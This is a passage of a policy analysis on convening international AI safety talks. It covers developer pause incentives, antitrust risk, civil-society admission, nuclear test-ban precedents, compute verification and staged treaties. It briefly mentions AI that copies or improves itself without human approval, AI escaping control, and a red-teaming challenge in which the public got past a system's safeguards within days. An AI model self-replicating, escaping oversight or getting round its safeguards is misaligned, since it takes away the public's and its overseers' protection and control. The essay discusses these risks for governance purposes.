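If a convener required published safety results, only about half of the ten leading Chinese developers in Concordia AI's count could attend. If it required evaluators with employee-like access, probably none could, since Chinese rules do not provide for such access. OpenAI might not meet that requirement either. Beijing would have reason to repeat its August 2026 complaint that American companies were writing the rules for everyone.

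A Chinese company's willingness to comply may also matter less than the Chinese government's, because the government can order the company to comply. Amodei's plan leaves Chinese companies to the last step, in which governments deal with one another. That makes sense for negotiating binding limits but works badly for choosing testing methods, because the engineers who test Chinese models would be absent while others decided how to test them.

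### Why does each company wait for the others?

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a company might not go first because stopping alone would change who leads the race without making it much safer.

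Suppose a developer has four rivals. Compared with carrying on as before, it gains 2 if all four slow down with it, because the lower risk is worth more than the lost sales. It loses 5 if even one rival carries on and takes its customers. If each rival independently keeps its word with probability q, the developer's expected gain from slowing down is

2q⁴ − 5(1 − q⁴) = 7q⁴ − 5.

This is positive only if q is above 92 per cent. With a single rival, 71 per cent would be enough. If embedded evaluators report any cheating so early that the developer can resume work after losing only 1, the confidence it needs in each of four rivals drops from 92 to 76 per cent. Amodei calls evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and on these numbers they could also make companies willing to make one.

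A convener will therefore get a more useful answer by asking a company what it would do if named rivals also slowed down than by asking whether it is ready to slow down.

### How does competition law get in the way?

Even companies willing to make commitments to one another might hold back for fear of breaking competition law. The Sherman Act, the main such law in the United States, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement without considering any justification. Agreements between competitors to restrict output are the standard example, and Felstead warns that a court might see a joint pause as one.

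He discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides independently, and much higher if they sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts with a common auditor fall in between. Duties to notify, verify and punish would make the pause more credible, but would also help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

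Courts may not accept safety as a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI. But a company that lost could owe three times the damage, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government did not.

The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chairman who called the request "moat-digging", suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading companies from competition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that other current and former officials also doubted that an exemption was needed. Jonathan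 Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety.

Kanter is probably right about exchanging warnings. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and incident reports are similar. But Mondaq notes that this guidance does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, so they are freer to agree to share incident reports than to agree on limits.

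Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that makes every developer stop at specified danger levels, because companies that stop to obey a law are not conspiring. Companies therefore have a reason to want government talks, since a treaty carried out through national laws would restrain their rivals and remove most of the legal risk. They can usually help design such rules together, because American courts generally protect competitors who jointly lobby the government. That protection is less certain when they lobby foreign governments, and it does not cover private agreements between companies.

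### What could a convener ask of civil society groups?

A group that will check the companies should be independent of them. OpenAI's terms for its assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and a convener could ask civil society groups for similar disclosures. The American Conservative claims that METR gets some of its money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. If every group had to disclose its funders, delegates could check such claims. Banning all ties to the companies would go too far, because a few funders pay for much of AI safety research and many of the specialists used to work for developers. In China, where groups need official approval to operate, a strict test of independence from government would exclude almost all of them.

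It is reasonable to require technical expertise from a group that will judge a testing method. The requirement makes less sense for a patients' association, which may know nothing about training models but can explain what happens when a hospital's systems fail.

A convener might also ask whom a group represents. ILO member states must choose their worker and employer delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations, and others can challenge the choice. Representation is harder to measure for a group that warns about human extinction than for a trade union, because the future people it wants to protect can't be members. Its warning may still be right, so it should not need a large membership to submit evidence.

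Governments that apply admission tests can use them to exclude their critics, even if the tests are reasonable. At the United Nations, a committee of 19 governments examines groups that want consultative status, which lets them attend meetings and submit statements. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about 15 years while India kept asking it questions, until the committee's parent body voted to admit it in December 2022. China has repeatedly blocked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, from becoming an observer at the UN's intellectual property agency. The convener of AI talks could make such obstruction harder by publishing the criteria, setting a deadline, and admitting any group that has not been rejected in writing by then.

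### What have outsiders contributed so far?

Outsiders can campaign for an agreement without being admitted to negotiations. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they would never allow. It gave examples but left the final list to governments. The call gave campaigners a common demand and a deadline for judging the result. By early December 2026, governments had not begun to negotiate such an agreement.

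Track II dialogues have produced more detailed proposals. At a dialogue in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists named several red lines, including AI that copies or improves itself without human approval and AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction. Such meetings also helped prepare the Geneva talks and discussed incident warnings before Washington did. Officials might have thought of these ideas themselves, but the dialogues gave them a starting point.

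Track II participants are often useful because they are close to their governments, as the academics in the early Oslo meetings were. An independence test designed for evaluators would therefore exclude the people best able to carry messages between governments. A convener choosing Track II participants should instead ask whether officials at home will listen to them.

### Should the three groups meet together?

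In a joint session of governments, companies and civil society groups, a critic or rival can immediately challenge what a company says. But companies are unlikely to describe their security problems in front of competitors. Representation can also be unequal, because a large developer can send twenty specialists when a charity can afford to send only one.

People speak more freely in caucuses, where each group meets the convener separately. A caucus of companies carries the greatest legal risk, because competitors would be discussing their plans without outsiders present. A government official and a competition lawyer should attend and keep the companies to a written agenda. The convener could also meet each company alone, but must be careful about passing on what it hears, because American courts have sometimes treated a middleman who carried assurances between competitors as part of an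 illegal agreement. Civil society groups will also suspect a private deal unless the convener publishes a summary.

Groups that would fail every admission test can still submit public comments. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission held a public inquiry in 2026 on collaboration between competitors in general, and Felstead reports that several submissions raised cooperation on AI safety. But comments don't allow much discussion, and officials may not read them carefully. The White House received over 10,000 comments on its AI plan in 2025, which would take one official about 42 working weeks to read at ten minutes each.

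The timing of a consultation affects what it can change. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), Trump announced a federal task force on 4 October 2026 that is to work with public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, and to report within 120 days. The report is therefore due by about the beginning of February 2027, months after American and Chinese officials first discussed an incident channel. The groups can still influence how the channel works, but the task force came too late to give them a say in whether it should come first.

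A convener that had not yet fixed the agenda could publish a short list of possible subjects and take comments for a month. If one subject were an incident channel, it could ask each developer privately which incidents it can detect, and ask hospitals and other likely victims which warnings they could use. They could all debate the resulting draft together before the governments decided.

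## Can conditions be met during the talks instead of before them?

If a consultation shows that some governments or companies are not ready, the convener can postpone the talks, or open them and let the parties meet the missing conditions during the talks.

### Wait a year or start now?

Suppose an agreement would be worth 100 to the parties now but only 70 in a year, because companies would have trained more dangerous models in the meantime. If the convener waits until the parties are readier, next year's talks have a 50 per cent chance of success, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 70 = 35. Talks that open now have only a 20 per cent chance. If they fail, the parties can try again next year, but the bad experience lowers their chance then from 50 to 40 per cent. Starting now is worth

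0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 70 = 20 + 22.4 = 42.4.

Starting is therefore better unless failure would cut the later chance below about 27 per cent. The table shows the effect of changing one of the other numbers.

| Change | Value of waiting | Value of starting now | Starting is better if the chance after a failure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 42.4 | 27% |
| The agreement is still worth 100 in a year | 50 | 52 | 38% |
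| The agreement is worth only 40 in a year | 20 | 32.8 | 0% |
| Talks now have a 5% chance | 35 | 31.6 | 45% |

All of these numbers are unknown for AI. The chance that talks held now would succeed depends on their subject, and is presumably much higher for incident warnings than for limits on training.

The loss from delay also depends on the subject. An incident channel that opens next year would be about as useful from then on as one that opens today, but limits on training may get harder to enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. It proposes that inspectors monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. If the trend continued, that threshold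 would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. After three years, a single chip would exceed it.

The effect of failed talks on later negotiations is the hardest thing to estimate. Governments waited two decades after the talks on a biological weapons protocol collapsed in 2001 before putting verification back on a working group's agenda, but new troop talks opened within five weeks after those in Vienna ended without a treaty.

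The calculation also assumes that an early agreement is as good as a later one and that the parties will be readier in a year. If they would use the year to build more data centres and not to prepare for talks, the 50 per cent figure is too high.

A convener can make starting more attractive by making failure less harmful. If a quiet meeting of experts fails, few people will notice, and the chance of success later might stay at 50 per cent. Even with a 5 per cent chance of success now, starting would then be worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 70 = 38.25, which is better than waiting.

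### Small steps on both sides

Both sides can meet a condition gradually during the talks, as Mitchell's panel suggested for disarmament in Northern Ireland. Suppose that governments A and B each have to make a concession that loses them 6 and gains the other 12. If A makes its whole concession first and B backs out, A loses 6. If they divide the concessions into six equal steps and take each step together, a government whose partner stops loses only 1 on that step. If they finish, each gains 12 − 6 = 6.

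The two governments could have turned China's August 2026 condition into a series of such steps, so that Washington would not have had to prove anything before Beijing did. First, both could have published the safety, disclosure and audit rules that applied to their AI companies. Each could then have answered the other's questions about how it enforced those rules, and finally required its companies to publish comparable safety reports.

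However, governments may not agree on which steps are equal. For example, a country's list of rules reveals little if the country doesn't enforce them. Some concessions, such as passing a reporting law, also can't be divided into smaller steps. The last step is a problem too, because a government can skip it without losing any later concessions. If each government expects the other to skip the last step, both may skip the one before it as well. They are less likely to do this if they expect to need each other in future talks.

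### Experts first: Geneva, 1958

Governments can also ask experts to settle a technical condition before diplomats negotiate. In the 1950s the United States would not accept a stand-alone ban on nuclear tests. In August 1957 it agreed to a two-year pause, but only if the Soviet Union also accepted restrictions on making material for nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union refused. President Eisenhower also doubted that anyone could reliably detect secret tests. In April 1958 he proposed a conference on detection alone, in effect dropping the demand for restrictions on weapons material. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first declined, but agreed after Eisenhower suggested that a technical agreement would lead towards a ban.

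Scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva on 1 July. They compared four ways to detect an explosion: sound waves, seismic waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. The hardest problem was telling an underground test from an earthquake. The Americans wanted 650 monitoring posts and the Soviets wanted 100 to 110. The British brokered a compromise of 160 to 170 on land and ten at sea. The experts estimated that this system would detect 90 per cent of underground explosions of five kilotons or more.

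On 21 August, after less than eight weeks, they announced that a workable control system was feasible. On 31 October, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened negotiations on a test ban, and they stopped testing for almost three years.

But the experts had not settled who would staff the posts or when inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet Union wanted its own citizens to run most of the posts on its territory, while the West wanted half the staff to come from another nuclear power. In January 1959 the Americans also presented data from newer underground tests, which suggested the system would work less well than the experts had thought. The Soviet negotiators objected to reopening the findings. The conference had met one condition by giving both sides a shared estimate of what they could detect, but they still did not trust each other's inspectors.

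American and Chinese experts could similarly study whether inspectors can tell if a data centre is training a new model or answering users' questions. They would have to protect their companies' secrets, and their findings might become outdated even sooner than those of 1958. If they found that inspectors could not tell the difference, a reluctant government could use that as an excuse to delay for years. But it would be better to learn this before signing a treaty that depended on such inspections.

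### Promises that wait for others

A contingent commitment is a promise that binds only once a stated event occurs or others make the same promise. The pause in nuclear testing began with several of these. In March 1958, the Soviet Union decided to stop testing if the other nuclear powers did. It had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a "gimmick". In May, Britain said it was willing to stop on 31 October, after finishing its hydrogen bomb tests, if the United States shared nuclear information. In August, Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the other two did. The later offers probably worked better partly because the date suited everyone, though all three countries rushed to carry out more tests before the pause.

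Such promises would help in the assurance game described earlier. A state that promises to hold back only if its rival does gets its best outcome (4) if the rival makes the same promise. If the rival refuses, both states race and the first gets 2, as it would have without the promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, the promise is worth little unless each state can check whether the other is keeping it.

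Contingent promises can also leave everyone waiting. If Washington will pass a reporting law only after Beijing does, and Beijing only after Washington, neither law will pass. The two governments can avoid this by agreeing on a date for both laws to take effect. A government may also take credit for a promise it never expects to have to keep, such as offering to stop training large models once every other developer in the world has stopped. A convener should therefore ask who can meet the condition and how the others would know it had been met.

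### Starting with a narrower subject

Negotiators for a nuclear test ban never agreed on inspections for underground explosions, so in 1963 they left underground tests out of the treaty. The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which governments could detect without sending inspectors into one another's territory. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August, and it took effect just over two months later.

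Radioactive fallout declined substantially. But the nuclear powers continued testing underground, and the arms race went on. France and China had not signed the treaty, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Governments did not agree on the text of a complete ban until 1996. Fallout had been the main reason for public concern about testing, so the partial ban may have weakened the pressure for a complete one.

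A narrow agreement is more likely to lead to a wider one if it sets a date for the next step, as governments did for ozone in 1985. The US-China dialogue on AI had no such plan in November 2026. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that as the technology advances, "so will the need to engage in new areas of risk management", but he did not commit either government to a timetable.

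Some experts doubt that the dialogue will lead to any limits. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two governments could still agree to review the incident channel after a year and decide whether to add a common testing method. A government that wanted only the channel could refuse to go further, but it would have to do so openly.

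### Who has to ratify?

A treaty can also leave a condition until after the talks by taking effect only when certain states have ratified it. Governments can then sign without taking on the main duties before their rivals do. The 1963 treaty needed ratification only by its three original signatories. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by all of the 44 states that had nuclear reactors or other advanced nuclear technology.

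The list gave each of the 44 countries a veto. India was on the list, objected that other governments were trying to force it to join the treaty, and blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

If the treaty had required any 35 of the 44 states to ratify, it would now be in force. But the United States, China and Russia could then legally have tested nuclear weapons while the 35 could not, which the requirement that all 44 ratify was meant to prevent.

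The 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America let each state decide whether to wait for the treaty's conditions to be met. By default, it would take effect only after every state in the region and several outside powers had joined, but any state could waive that requirement for itself. Most did, so the ban could begin among them while more cautious governments waited for the rest to join.

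An AI treaty could take effect once states with a set share of total computing power had joined, instead of requiring named states to join. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the total and China has 15 per cent. If the threshold were 80 per cent, the treaty could take effect without China but not without the United States. Any threshold above 85 per cent would require both.

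A limit on training would not work without both countries, so requiring both to take part would sacrifice little. An agreement to exchange incident warnings should have a much lower threshold, because even two states can benefit from it.

### What must exist before obligations begin?

Some conditions that seem necessary for talks are needed only when promises become binding.

| Subject | Needed before talks | Needed before obligations begin |
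|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Officials who may discuss the subject | A definition of an incident, a law that makes companies report, and staff who can judge the reports |
| Shared testing | Experts who may meet foreign colleagues | A method that both sides can repeat, and rules to protect secrets |
| Limits on training | Experts who know what inspectors could detect | Records of where chips are, tested inspection methods, and the legal power to stop a training run |

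An incident channel needs domestic reporting duties because a government cannot pass on a warning it never received. Suppose a company notices 90 per cent of serious incidents and voluntarily reports half of those to its government, which passes on 90 per cent of the reports in time. The other government then learns of 41 per cent of the incidents (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9). If a law raises the company's reporting rate from 50 to 90 per cent, that share rises to 73 per cent.

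Reporting duties also affect whether one government can believe the other's denials. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that a break-in by AI agents at sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Without reports from its companies, a government might honestly deny responsibility and be wrong.

The two governments can discuss the channel while they write these laws. They could start by defining "incident". Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted in the same article, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Melanie Sisson, a Brookings researcher, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. She told VOA that both countries' leaders should quickly hear of anything affecting nuclear command systems.

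The governments could exchange warnings voluntarily at first, then require prompt warnings from the day both reporting laws take effect. But if one government hid a serious accident during the voluntary period, the other might lose interest before the requirement began. Paul Triolo also thinks that whether the channel survives tense periods would depend on how well the governments protect sensitive information.

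Limits on training require much more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists research problems, most of which had received little or no work as of early 2025. Ordinary computer security research rarely considers a case in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users all help their government deceive a foreign inspector. Funding was also modest. Grants for one approach, building guarantees about a chip's use into its hardware, came to $4.1 million in 2024, and funders announced a further $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. The paper suggests developing and piloting the tools, then having world-class experts try to defeat them, and only then manufacturing them widely.

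Governments might not have to wait for ideal verification tools. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many of these tools are not yet feasible, but say that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. What can be verified therefore depends partly on how much access governments will allow. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, an analysis of how such limits might end, Finke (2026) still assumes that governments could not use chip controls to shut down one another's AI development.

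Inspectors would find large data centres much more easily than small ones. According to Scher and colleagues, one H100 chip uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. Sixteen chips use only about 11 kilowatts. The large cluster could also reach the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose in less than three hours, while the small one would need two years. Their plan would therefore register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day, those of 1,000 by the tenth day and those of 100 by the hundredth, leaving the smallest until the second year.

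Satellites do not show what the chips are doing, so inspectors would still need to go inside. The governments might also disagree about how many chips existed at the start. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A dispute over the starting count could hold up an agreement, as the dispute over the number of Soviet-bloc troops did in Vienna.

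### A treaty in stages

The proposal by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute aims to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10²², and restrict research that would make AI more capable. The 10²⁴ limit is strict, since they estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much.

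They admit that governments lack the political will for such an agreement, so they outline a possible path towards it:

- The United States and China promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and begin tracking chips and researching verification.
- They set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential information about their data centres every year, and warn each other of large training runs.
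- They negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
- The full agreement takes effect, and the world works on making superintelligence safe before anyone builds it.

Under the plan Scher and colleagues describe, the talks would produce verification. Washington and Beijing have begun in a different order, agreeing on an incident channel without a public promise about AI attacks. This does not contradict Scher and colleagues, who call their path hypothetical, but it suggests that governments will take whichever step is easiest.

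A gradual path also conflicts with their case for urgency. If the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, after five years it will be 1/243 of what it is today. A training run at the 10²⁴ limit would then produce a model as capable as one that needs 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today. To keep the original protection, the governments would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which the draft requires monitoring. The draft lets a technical body revise the thresholds, but the United States or China could veto any revision.

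The talks might also stop after the early steps. A government that learned where its rival's data centres were might have what it wanted and refuse to discuss limits. The rival would worry about this, especially since the draft permits military action against AI hardware as a last resort.

The terms for leaving could also keep governments from joining. A country that leaves must give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters or make them unusable. This would reassure the remaining members, but a government that would lose the use of its large clusters by leaving will want to be very sure before it joins.

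### Limits first, conditions for lifting them later

Finke instead proposes that the parties accept a limit on training from the start and give a new organisation up to five years to propose the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions must cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they can extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

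Finke borrows the idea of two stages from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. But he thinks AI develops too fast for governments to postpone the limits themselves, so he postpones the decision about when to lift them. He also rates the possible conditions:

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Has a good precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
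| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| AI has caused no incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations have progressed | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed period is easy to verify, but developers could use it to prepare to race when it ended. An absence of incidents would be weak evidence that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident. Finke considers progress in safety the most accurate condition but admits it is hard to measure. He cites a test in which people spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days, so whether the system passed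 would have depended on which test the treaty required.

Finke's design would let governments begin without agreeing on what would make advanced AI safe. It would not help much with governments that reject binding limits, as Trump's did in 2026, because it starts with those limits. Finke assumes that the parties already fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

His terms let a party leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. This makes leaving easier, and therefore joining less risky, than under the draft by Scher and colleagues, but the other parties can count on each party's restraint for only four months ahead.

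Finke says that the agreement "should end after 5 years", so a government that wanted to resume large training runs could apparently reject every proposed condition and wait. If the limits instead continued by default, a government that wanted to keep them could block the conditions. Finke suggests that the parties could let a chosen group of signatories approve the conditions. No single government outside the group could then block them, but one that strongly objected could still leave with four months' notice.
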